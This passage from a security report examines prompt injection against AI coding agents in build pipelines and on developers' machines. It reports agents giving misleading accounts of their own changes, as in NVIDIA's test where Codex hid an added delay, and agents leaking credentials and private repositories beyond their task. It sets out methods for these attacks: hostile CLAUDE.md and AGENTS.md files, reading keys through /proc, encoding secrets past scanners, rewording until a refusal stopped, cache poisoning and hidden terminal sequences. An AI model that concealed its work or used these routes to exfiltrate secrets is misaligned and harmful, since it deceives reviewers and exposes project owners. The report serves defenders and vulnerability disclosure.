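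The change also broke existing pipelines. Google warned that pipelines relying on automatic trust would stop loading their settings, and that some workflows affected by the allowlist change might fail silently. The maintainer of an unattended job may learn of the change only when someone notices that new issues haven't been sorted.

### How a contributor's file gains the owner's authority

Before the agent starts a code review, GitHub's standard checkout step copies the project onto the runner as it would look with the contribution merged. If the contributor has added or changed an instruction file, the runner gets that version, though nobody has accepted it.

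The harness loads the instruction file before the agent reads the contribution. Isbarov and colleagues found this in the tools of all three major vendors. Gemini CLI loads GEMINI.md as trusted memory, Codex searches the project's folders for AGENTS.md, and the Claude Code Action instructs the model to always follow CLAUDE.md. The stranger's text therefore reaches the model where the owner's guidance should be, and the model can't distinguish the two.

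Developers can train a model to distrust pull request descriptions, since outsiders write them. Training it to distrust instruction files is harder, because those files exist so that the owner can tell the agent about the project's conventions. An agent that readily ignored them would be less useful.

GitHub's usual protection against hostile contributions helps only partly. If a workflow uses the `pull_request` trigger, GitHub withholds the project's stored secrets when a contribution comes from a stranger's copy of the project, so the stranger's code can't run with the project's full privileges. However, an instruction file works by directing an agent that already has some privileges of its own. Isbarov and colleagues found that a hostile file could manipulate a review even under `pull_request`. Some of their credential thefts needed the more permissive `pull_request_target`, which maintainers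 often choose because it lets an agent review outside contributions automatically.

More files are also gaining this authority. Gemini CLI can load custom commands from files in the project, and the Claude Code Action supports custom tools. Isbarov and colleagues did not test either as an attack route, but a project that blocked only the three well-known instruction files would leave both open.

### GitInject's attacks on live repositories

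GitInject, the test system that Isbarov and colleagues built, runs real workflows on GitHub. For each run, it creates a new public repository, adds the workflow, source files and any secrets, and submits the hostile pull request or issue. When the workflow finishes, GitInject checks the outcome and deletes the repository. For most attacks, it looks for an effect on GitHub, such as a token in a comment, so a successful injection can't corrupt the result. If the attack aimed to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, another model judges the review, and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

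Researchers tried eleven attack scenarios, five times each, on five workflows with agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. At least one high-severity attack worked against every provider's agent. The researchers used the published workflows, except that they switched Google's to `pull_request_target` so that secrets would be available. Google documents this option with a security warning.

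In one scenario, the pull request added a module to protect a website against forged requests, but a flaw in the module could let an attacker work out a secret token by measuring response times. The pull request also added a CLAUDE.md file claiming that a separate team reviewed code of this kind. Claude's review described the token comparison as properly handled, but when the researchers left the file out, Claude found the flaw.

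The same attacks often failed when the researchers put the text in the pull request's description.

| Model | Attacks that worked through a pull request or issue | Attacks that worked through an instruction file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
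| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Isbarov and colleagues report that the file attack worked where the pull request attack failed in 10 of 14 direct comparisons. Those 14 cover only the seven models on which a file attack ever worked. Including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on which neither attack worked, the count is 10 of 18. Both attacks worked in four of the other eight comparisons, and neither worked in the remaining four.

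Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed both files, so the results don't show that newer models have solved the problem. How the newest models respond to a hostile instruction file is still unknown, because all nine models tested are older than the ones that resisted Nakibly and Babo's collection of real attacks, and that collection contained no instruction files.

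Five runs give only a rough idea of how often an attack works. Isbarov and colleagues use Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range of success rates that fits a small number of trials. If an attack fails in all n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is

z² / (n + z²)

where z is about 1.96. With five runs, this is 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4%. An attack that failed five times out of five could thus have a true success rate as high as 43.4%, and one that worked every time could have a rate as low as 56.6%. These two ranges don't overlap, so five runs are enough to show that a file works better than a pull request when the results are five out of five and zero out of five. They are not enough to show that Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4 is safe. It would take about 73 failures in a row to bring the upper end down to 5%.

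The results don't seem to depend on exact wording. Isbarov and colleagues had a model write ten paraphrases of two attacks and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every paraphrase worked in the file and none worked in the pull request. File attacks on Claude Code also succeeded every time on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On Hugging Face, a credential theft also worked from the pull request's description. The researchers suspect that the agent there gives the description the same authority as the file, but they did not check.

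In a denial-of-wallet attack, the hostile text only has to make the agent do a lot of work, because the victim pays for the unwanted model use. The attack worked on agents from all four providers. With Claude Opus 4.7, a pull request of the maximum length cost the project's owner $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused, so an attacker can waste some of the owner's money even if the model recognises the attack.

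### Why simulators missed most of these attacks

Researchers often test agents in simulators, which imitate tools and return invented results. Isbarov and colleagues compared three of them with GitInject on 69 attack routes to see whether the simulators would have found the same problems. On GitHub, 14 of the attacks worked and 55 failed. AgentDojo classified 10 of the 14 working attacks as safe and predicted that eight of the 55 failed attacks would work. InjecAgent and ToolEmu each missed all 14.

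The simulators missed attacks because they had no real runner. In one case, the checkout step leaves a credential in a file on the runner, and an agent that follows the hostile text can read it. The file doesn't exist in the simulator, so the attack appears to fail. In other cases, a simulator showed attacks succeeding that would fail when run on GitHub, because it didn't apply the sandbox and network limits that stop them there.

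GitHub's rules can also defeat an attack. A model generated the idea for one attack, which hid instructions in the error log of a failed test and worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When the attempt came from a stranger's account, GitHub left out a detail that the workflow checks for. The workflow never started, so the researchers dropped the scenario.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with GitHub on 79.7% of the 69 routes, compared with 73.9% for AgentDojo. Their agreement was higher because they predicted that every attack would fail, which was correct for 55 routes. A test can therefore score well overall without identifying any successful attacks.

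The 71.4% figure shouldn't be read as AgentDojo's general error rate, because the researchers chose many of the tasks for their dependence on a real runner, and with only 14 successful attacks, the 95% interval runs from 45.4% to 88.3%. The researchers also acknowledge that these simulators were not designed for build pipelines.

### A dependency that writes AGENTS.md

A hostile instruction file can come from a dependency as well as from a contribution. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test by the company's red team. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting in a small program that depended on a library the red team had written. During the build, the library checked for an environment variable that is present in Codex's containers and, on finding it, wrote an AGENTS.md file. On an ordinary developer's machine, the library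 would have behaved normally.

Codex followed the file's instructions and added a five-minute delay to the program. It was also under instructions to leave the delay out of its description of the change. It put a comment in the code asking any AI that summarised the pull request not to mention the delay. The red team had switched off the agent's internet access, but this didn't help because the harm was in the code the agent proposed.

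OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack doesn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. This is reasonable, since the library was already running code in the container and could have edited the program itself, and anyone who read the changed lines would have seen the delay either way. But the instruction file made the change harder to notice by getting the agent to describe its work misleadingly. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary, or a second agent that relies on it, might approve the change.

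A trust question at the start of the task would not have caught this attack, because the file didn't exist yet. A filter on instruction files in the contribution would also have missed it, because the file came from a dependency. NVIDIA recommends pinning each dependency to an exact version and monitoring AGENTS.md for unexpected changes.

### Whether a person would have helped

The evidence that the missing user is the main problem in these attacks is weaker than one might expect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and the company later reported the 97% mentioned earlier. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying attention to them. However, a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless.

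The experiment in which Anthropic planted a dangerous command is better evidence. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with the classifier's, case by case. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Of the 1,053 commands, 110 got past both. Adding one of these testers to the classifier would therefore have made almost no difference.

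Many users also answer permission questions in advance, much as the author of a workflow does. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed language interpreters, which is almost as permissive. About 62% had used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command.

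The folder trust question can leave users with too little information to make a good decision. A project can configure MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools, and a user who trusts the folder may also be allowing those programs to run. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* compared what four coding tools showed users about this. Gemini CLI listed the servers and Cursor's tool gave a general warning, but GitHub's Copilot CLI didn't mention them. Claude Code used to warn about the servers and let users continue without them, but version 2.1 replaced the warning with a general safety question.

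The trust question can also come too late. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes a flaw in which Claude Code checked the state of a project before asking the user whether to trust it. A malicious project could use that check to run its own program, whatever the user then answered.

Permission prompts would not have stopped GitInject's manipulated review either, because the agent did nothing that needed approval. It read the code and left a flaw out of its report, which a person could have caught only by reviewing the code independently. In the Gemini CLI case, by contrast, a trust question would at least have given someone a chance to stop the malicious settings from loading.

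### How often the classifier is wrong

If people add so little when they answer prompts, an automatic classifier may be an adequate substitute in an unattended run. Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented example. Its classifier skips actions such as reading files or making ordinary edits inside the project folder, but reviews most others, including commands and web requests that no rule has already settled. A quick check flags anything that looks suspicious, and a slower check reasons about what was flagged before deciding.

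In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withheld the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. It also withheld the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A separate program scans that material and warns the agent if something looks like an attack.

Anthropic tested the quick check alone and then both checks together.

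| Test material | Error measured | Quick check | Both checks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real tool calls by employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check greatly reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. This trade-off makes sense when frequent interruptions might lead users to turn the system off. During an unattended run, no user is there to be annoyed by false alarms or to notice a dangerous action, so the run's owner might prefer the stricter version. The 17% figure is uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, which gives a Wilson interval of about 9% to 30%.

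In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a pull request has not clearly asked it to overwrite the project's history. Such mistakes could be more common in a pipeline, where the only evidence of consent may be a general instruction someone wrote months earlier.

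Anthropic later strengthened the classifier using some of the synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, had run against it. The classifier's miss rate across Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were deliberately difficult. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, had recommended using it in isolated environments.

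Anthropic has also changed what happens when the classifier keeps blocking a headless agent. In an interactive session, three blocks in a row or twenty in total return control to the user. A headless run originally stopped at the same point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a blocked action in a headless run doesn't execute, but the agent keeps working. This keeps a few false alarms from ending a long job, but gives an agent that is following hostile instructions more chances to get an action past the classifier. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 44% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent because the classifier can see the agent's earlier tool calls, so the actual risk could be higher or lower.

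The classifier infers what the user wants from their messages. If a pipeline pastes a stranger's bug report into the prompt, the classifier may mistake the stranger's words for the user's request. Anthropic already guards against a similar mistake when one agent delegates a task to another. The second agent receives the task as if a user had written it, so the classifier checks it before the handover.

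The current classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, which may be the contributor's version in a pull request review. The error rates in the table come from employees' sessions and synthetic examples of data theft, so they don't measure how well the classifier works when a stranger has written the prompt or the instruction file.

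## How a steered run reaches secrets and sends them out

In most of the thefts researchers have demonstrated on GitHub, a steered agent read a credential already on the runner and posted the credential where it normally posts its output.

### Where secrets sit during a run

A pipeline agent's harness needs a key to call the model and a token to read issues and post comments. Microsoft (2026), in an analysis of the Claude Code Action, notes that a runner may also hold cloud credentials, tokens for publishing packages and keys to other companies' services. The workflow's author decides which of these to supply, and an agent that only sorts issues can end up on the same machine as the key used to release the software.

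Many of these secrets reach the job as environment variables. When one program starts another, the new program normally gets a copy of the first one's variables. A key meant only for the harness therefore also reaches every command the agent runs, unless the harness removes it first.

Other secrets are in files. Git, which copies the project onto the runner, keeps settings for each copy, and the GitInject tests showed that GitHub's checkout step can leave a credential on disk for the agent to find. Codex had a related problem, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a second-hand summary of work by the security company BeyondTrust. Codex copied repositories from an address that contained the user's GitHub token. It also inserted the branch name into a setup script without checking it, so an attacker could hide a command in the name that sent the token away, without having to persuade a model of anything.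 OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 5 February 2026.

Claude Code can also save secrets in a project's own folder. When a developer tells it to stop asking about a command, it stores the whole command in a settings file there, including any password in the command. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of this file, across 1,994 repositories. In a private project, the same file gives a steered agent passwords that the workflow's author never meant to supply.

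Some values on a runner are useful mainly because an attacker can exchange them for more powerful credentials. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) explains that the Claude Code Action gets access to GitHub this way. It requests a signed statement from GitHub of which workflow is running, sends the statement to Anthropic's server, and receives a token that can change code, issues and workflow files. The two values needed to request the statement are environment variables. An attacker who copies them can repeat the exchange and get a powerful token, even though the project's maintainer never stored one.

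GitHub lets a workflow cache files, such as downloaded dependencies, so that later runs don't have to fetch them again. These caches don't normally contain credentials, but an attacker who controls a job without secrets can use one to take over a job that has them, if the first job can save a program that the second later runs. Discarding the runner after each job doesn't prevent this, because GitHub stores the cache elsewhere.

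### Hiding a secret from one process

Some harnesses remove secrets from the environment before they run a command for the agent. The harness keeps its own copy, including the key it needs to call the model. On Linux, the /proc directory exposes information about each running process as files, including the environment variables the process started with. A program can often read these files for other processes under the same user account, so a command that never received the key may still be able to read it from the harness.

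Microsoft found a different gap in the Claude Code Action. When outsiders could trigger the action, it ran shell commands in a sandbox with the secrets removed. But the agent's tool for reading files ran inside the Claude Code process, so it could open the /proc file that describes that process. That file contained the Anthropic API key.

In Microsoft's laboratory test, the hostile text presented the theft as a compliance review and told the model to leave off the first few characters of the key. This made the model less likely to recognise the key as a credential and refuse to print it. It also got the key past GitHub's secret scanner, which masks text in known credential formats. The attacker could put the missing characters back because all keys of this type start with them.

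Microsoft's researchers first had an AI model probe the action from outside for an hour, but it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after giving the model the code and directing its analysis. They reported it on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a fix that stops the reading tool from opening several files in /proc.

Microsoft demonstrated this theft but doesn't describe anyone using it against a real project. It began the research after seeing real injection attempts. In one, a bot followed an attacker's instructions and added a hidden script to a documentation page. The script would have stolen visitors' login tokens if someone had merged the change and published the page. The attacker was working in a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes this was to test the attack before using it elsewhere.

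### Permitted channels as egress

A network filter can't stop a steered agent from posting a secret in a comment, as in GitLab's example of a review agent. On a public project, the agent can also leak the secret through commits and edited issues, which anyone can read. The filter allows this traffic because the job requires it.

RyotaK found several such channels in workflows that Anthropic used or published as examples. An agent with permission to update issues could write secrets into an issue's description. The Claude Code Action also posted a summary of each run, which was public by default. A command for displaying an issue accepted a full web address in place of an issue number, so the agent could send out a secret by including it in the address. Anthropic turned off the summary by default and restricted the command to issue numbers.

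Permission to edit issues may sound harmless, but RyotaK describes how an attacker could use it to take over a project that ran two common Claude workflows:

1. The attacker opens an issue, which starts a bug-sorting agent that anyone may trigger. Hostile text in the issue makes the agent include its GitHub token in the public summary.
2. The token allows its holder to edit issues. The attacker waits for a maintainer to open an issue that calls Claude, then changes the text before the agent reads it.
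3. The agent treats the changed text as the maintainer's and reveals the values needed to request a token with write access.
4. The attacker uses that token to add malicious code.

This is the time-of-check to time-of-use flaw again, here with a stolen token that lets the attacker edit someone else's text. Anthropic now ignores issues and comments edited after the trigger.

Projects that copied Anthropic's example for sorting issues inherited its open trigger. RyotaK reported the example in January 2026 and published his account in June, after several rounds of fixes and bypasses. He says attackers had exploited variants of the misconfiguration by then. His timeline includes only one such case, Cline, and the attacker's exact route there is less certain than his wording suggests.

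### Guan's attacks on three GitHub agents

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan described credential thefts from three agents, each carried out entirely through GitHub. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University assisted him, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Guan called the method "Comment and Control", which is also the title of the study that introduced JAW. His account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), gives the following results.

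| Agent | What leaked | Where it appeared | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Code Security Review | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | A pull request comment and the job's log | $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action | Gemini API key | A public issue comment | $1,337 |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | Four credentials, including GitHub and Copilot tokens | An encoded file in a pull request | $500 |

To attack the Claude agent, Guan put hostile text in a pull request's title. The agent returned the credentials as a "security finding", which the workflow posted as usual. The same output went into the job's log, where an attacker could collect it without leaving anything odd in the discussion. GitHub normally withholds secrets from strangers' pull requests, so the attack works only if the project has relaxed that rule or the attacker already has some access.

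The Copilot attack had to get past more protection. GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned each commit for credentials before the agent could push it, and used a firewall that allowed connections only to approved addresses. Guan hid the hostile text in an HTML comment, so the maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw an ordinary request. Copilot then listed the running processes with their environment variables. The shell's variables contained no secrets, but the process that had started it and a separate tool server still held the credentials. Copilot encoded the list, which kept the scanner from recognizing the credentials, and pushed it to GitHub. The firewall had to allow that connection because Copilot delivers its work there.

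A better scanner might recognise that encoding, but a model can rewrite text in endless ways, and the attacker needs only one that the scanner doesn't detect. If the model had had no access to the credentials, the scanner and the firewall would have mattered much less.

The vendors accepted the reports but did not fully acknowledge the problem. Anthropic rated the severity of its flaw 9.4 out of 10, yet said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked the program that Guan had used to list processes and added security advice to its documentation. Guan points out that an agent can get the same information by reading the files in /proc. Microsoft later did something similar with the file-reading tool in the main Claude Code Action.

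GitHub first closed the Copilot report, saying that the problem was already known and that it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and called the leak an architectural limitation. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, GitHub's March plans already included narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

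These attacks were demonstrations, and Guan published the test repository he used for the one on Claude. The risk to other users depended partly on whether they heard about the attacks. According to Highload's *Дослідники легко зламали агентів, підключених до GitHub Actions. Компанії не афішують проблему*, which relays reporting by The Register, none of the three vendors had published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier administrators use to track a flaw. Guan said he knew of users still running vulnerable versions.

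### Novee's findings after each patch

Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own repositories. According to Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, he used the default configurations so that the vendors couldn't blame a careless customer. In Anthropic's case he found one flaw, a second after the company fixed the first, and a third after it fixed the second.

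The first flaw was in Claude Code's 23 checks on shell commands, which passed an option for Git as harmless text. Git treated the same text as the location of a program to run, so Meged could run his own code on the runner. Anthropic removed the agent's shell access, but Meged then stole secrets with read-only commands that Claude Code approved automatically. After another fix, he sent data out through the public download counts on Hugging Face.

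Claude Code had pre-approved the whole Hugging Face site for its web-fetching tool. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity agency, explains that the tool could request any address on the site without permission, even if the project's allowlist would have excluded that address. Anyone can publish files on Hugging Face, and the site counts their downloads. An attacker could publish a set of files and have the agent fetch some of them in a pattern that encoded the secret, then read the pattern from the download counts. The agent wouldn't have to post anything or contact a server that the attacker owned.

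Meged argues that the flaws all arise because the harness approves each step without checking whether another step has made it unsafe. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he describes a harness that approves a command because it only reads, and later publishes the agent's output because that is the job. Each decision is reasonable on its own, but if the command reads something private and the output includes it, the harness publishes it.

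OpenAI's Codex workflow for finding duplicate issues had a similar flaw. It ran the agent twice in the same folder. An attacker could steer the first run into writing an AGENTS.md file, which the second run, with more privileges, loaded as trusted instructions. OpenAI split the two runs into isolated jobs. In Gemini CLI, a command could read its parent process's secrets through /proc. Meged's work on this contributed to the advisory that Google rated 10.0.

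These flaws may be an ordinary series of bugs rather than a structural problem. Witts reports that the vendors have patched all of them, and Meged himself says that Anthropic's fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy. The attacks also became more awkward, since reading a secret from download counts takes much more preparation than reading it in a comment. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of the Hugging Face flaw, lists no known exploitation as of 23 June, and INCIBE rates the flaw as medium severity. Novee builds agents that test other companies' security, so it benefits if people believe patches aren't enough.

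Still, the number of possible combinations supports Meged's argument. An agent with ten ways to read data and six ways to send it out has sixty pairs, and each new way to read adds six more. Longer chains, such as the one through AGENTS.md, add further combinations. A vendor that fixes reported pairs one at a time can work competently for a long time and still have pairs left to fix. RyotaK had a similar experience with Claude Code, and by June he had reported about 50 separate ways to get around its permission system and run commands.

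Meged demonstrated these attacks and reported them to the vendors. Novee also found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. Those projects might be exposed, but the finding doesn't show that anyone has attacked them.

### GitLost

An agent can leak private data without accessing a credential. *GitLost* (Levi, July 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Noma obtained the contents of a private repository by opening an issue in a public one. They used GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets teams write instructions for an agent in ordinary language.

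The agent in the test started when an issue was assigned. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post comments. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, and the agent fetched the README files from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment.

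The agent used only the access it had been given for its job, so hiding tokens from it would have made no difference. A secret scanner wouldn't have helped either, because a private document looks like any other text. GitHub had safeguards that should have made the agent refuse, but Levi kept changing the wording until a single added word led the model to answer in a different form instead of refusing.

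Noma called this a vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) attributed the leak to how the workflow was set up. Both descriptions have some merit. Someone had given an agent that reads strangers' issues access to private repositories, and a narrower permission would have prevented the leak. But once the agent had that access, only the model's judgement could keep private text out of a public reply. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported that the flaw had no fix in code and that GitHub had not yet documented it.

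BeyondMachines (2025) had already reported in May that Invariant Labs used a malicious issue to reach private repositories through GitHub's connector for agents, the tool Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta. That attack required a user to ask an assistant to look at the issues, whereas automation handled that step in Noma's test, which used repositories the researchers controlled.

### Cline's issue bot and the shared cache

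With Cline, an open-source coding agent, someone did use a stolen credential to publish software. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a bot that used the Claude Code Action to sort new GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the bot by opening an issue, and the bot could run shell commands, according to *Post-mortem*, the company's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026).

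The workflow inserted each issue's title into the prompt. In *Clinejection*, adnanthekhan describes testing this in a copy of the project. He wrote a title that told the agent to install a package whose installation script ran code of his choice. Claude Opus 4.5 complied in every attempt. It had no chance to inspect the script first, because the script ran as soon as the installation began.

The bot's permissions were fairly narrow. It could read the code and edit issues but couldn't change the code, and the only valuable secret supplied to it directly was an Anthropic API key. However, it shared a cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. Using the cache, an attacker could get from the bot to the publishing tokens:

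1. Hostile text in an issue title makes the bot run the attacker's code.
2. The code fills the project's cache with more than 10 GB of junk. It can't overwrite existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones to make room.
3. The code saves altered dependencies under the names that the nightly workflow will look for.
4. The nightly workflow starts at about 2 a.m. UTC, loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code with the publishing tokens available.

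The cache names were easy to match because, as Willison (2026) explains, both workflows built them from the operating system and a fingerprint of the project's dependency list. The attack also became faster on 20 November 2025, when GitHub began removing excess cache entries immediately instead of once every 24 hours. An attacker can now clear and refill the cache in a single run.

The tokens for publishing Cline's nightly releases could also publish its regular releases. The two stores for Cline's editor extension tied tokens to the publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for nightly and regular versions. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, both versions of the command-line tool belonged to the same package.

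adnanthekhan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February, and then it removed the bot within 30 minutes. Outsiders had been able to start the bot for 50 days, including 39 after the first report.

### Why the npm token still worked

Cline began replacing its publishing tokens on the day it removed the bot. It replaced those for the editor extension, but someone deleted the wrong token on npm. Cline then checked the organisation's management page on npm, which listed no active tokens even though the exposed one was still active.

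Cline had another chance to find the mistake on 10 February, when an anonymous person told adnanthekhan that they had working Cline credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, an extension store. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit checked published releases, so it couldn't show whether the old npm token still worked. That token did still work, though Cline maintains that it had properly replaced the OpenVSX token on 9 February.

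At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The main program was identical to the previous release. The only addition was an installation step that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without asking the user. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and revoked the right token.

The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw*. Fewer people may have been affected, since automated systems also download packages. The damage was small mainly because of what the attacker chose to add. The attacker could have used the same token to publish a version that stole credentials from every machine that installed it.

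### What remains inferred about the attacker's route

Cline has confirmed that someone used a compromised token to publish the package. How that person got the token is less certain. Rizwan explains in the post-mortem what an attacker could have done through the bot and the cache, but doesn't say the investigation found that the token was stolen that way.

The best evidence that the cache was poisoned is in the records of Cline's nightly workflow. Between 31 January and 3 February, several runs failed in an unusual way that adnanthekhan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, his own public tool for demonstrating cache attacks. He concluded that someone had probably poisoned the cache. He called the issue bot the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the attacker had used it. Whoever tampered with the cache may not be the person who published the package two weeks later.

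Later accounts differ on how certain the attack route is. The Hacker News (2026) presents the route from the bot through the cache to the token as fact. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" it, and SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token. Isbarov and colleagues attribute the theft to prompt injection through the bot. That is the most likely explanation, given the signs of tampering while the bot was still running, but the published evidence doesn't include the injection itself.

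## Console tools on a developer's machine

A console tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI runs on the developer's own computer, which usually holds much more worth stealing than the machines that ran the agents in the GitHub thefts. Those machines exist for a single job, while the developer's computer stays in use afterwards.

### What a console tool inherits

A program a developer starts from a terminal runs under the developer's user account. Operating systems mostly control access to files by account, so the program can open nearly everything the developer can, including files from projects unrelated to the task. It can also change files that outlast the session, such as the one the shell reads each time a terminal opens.

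Command-line tools for GitHub, npm and cloud services store a token after the first login so that the developer doesn't have to log in again for every command. An agent that runs one of these tools under the developer's account is therefore already logged in, and doesn't have to find the token.

An agent that follows a hostile instruction on a developer's machine has access to the same files and logins as ordinary malware. In May 2026, for example, someone published a malicious version of Nx Console, an editor extension for a popular set of build tools. According to Nx, it looked for GitHub and npm tokens, the SSH keys that open remote servers, cloud credentials, and the `.env` files where projects keep passwords. If the developer had an open command-line session with the password manager 1Password, it took the contents of that too. Nx told users to replace every credential on the disk and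 any that a program could have created with the saved logins.

### Output that controls the terminal

A terminal receives text and formatting in a single stream. It displays most characters, but the escape character marks the start of a command to the terminal, for example to change the text colour, move the cursor or clear the screen. Programs have used these commands, called terminal escape sequences, for decades to display things like progress bars. Escape sequences become a security problem when a program prints untrusted text without removing them first.

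Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa*, a December 2024 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, showed that this old problem also affects console tools that use LLMs. Another researcher, Leon Derczynski, had just shown that many models can output the escape character. Rehberger wrote a small console program that sent a file or web page to a model and printed the summary. When the page contained hostile instructions, the model put escape sequences in its summary, and the terminal executed them.

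Some of the effects, such as beeping and flashing text, were only a nuisance, but others could leak data or run code. The output could place a command on the user's clipboard. Most of the terminals Rehberger tried removed the line break that would have run the command as soon as the user pasted it, but some didn't. In Apple's Terminal, a sequence could also trigger a DNS lookup, which translates a website name into a network address. An attacker who got the model to put private data in the name would receive that data through the lookup, without the user clicking anything.

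Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) describes how an attacker can use the same sequences to hide instructions even from a user who reads carefully. Trail of Bits tested Claude Code 0.2.76 with a malicious MCP server that offered the agent an extra tool. The server's reply described the user's computers and included one sentence, in white text on a white background, that named a server for downloading Python packages. The user saw nothing unusual, but the model read the sentence and later recommended the attacker's server. Other sequences hid the instructions by moving the cursor back so that a fake scan report overwrote them, or by clearing the screen after they were printed.

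A server may be able to influence an agent before the agent uses any of the server's tools. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains that the harness gives the model each tool's description as soon as it connects to the server, so instructions in a description can affect how the agent uses its other tools.

A developer watching the screen could not have seen the hidden sentence. An editor would have shown the odd characters in the server's code. The recommendation was visible, so someone might have asked why Python packages had to come from an unfamiliar address. In a headless run, the output usually goes to a log, where escape sequences do nothing until somebody displays the log in a terminal. They can then mislead the person investigating the run. Rehberger recommends that programs print control characters in a visible, harmless form by default, and standard tools for reading logs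 have an option that does this.

The fix is simple because every escape sequence that modern terminals recognise begins with the same character, which a harness can replace before printing. Tools have adopted this fix unevenly. Trail of Bits found no filtering in Claude Code when it tested the tool, but that version is far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Trail of Bits now offers a wrapper that removes control characters from what MCP servers send and asks for approval when a tool's description changes. Almost a year after the Claude Code test, *GHSA-4HMJ-39M8-JWC7* (CVE Reports, 2026) described the same mistake in the open-source agent OpenClaw, where sequences in a tool's metadata could disguise the approval prompt and lead a user to allow a different action from the one they intended. The advisory rated the severity at 5.3 out of 10.

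Attackers can also use invisible characters in GitHub posts, and removing the escape character doesn't remove these. Daniel Vaughan's *The Invisible Payload* (2026) summarises a July paper by Rashidi in which a malicious server uses invisible characters to hide instructions in a tool's description. Mainstream terminals, chat windows and code editors don't display these characters, so the developer sees only the visible part of the description when approving it.

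### Commands that don't show what will run

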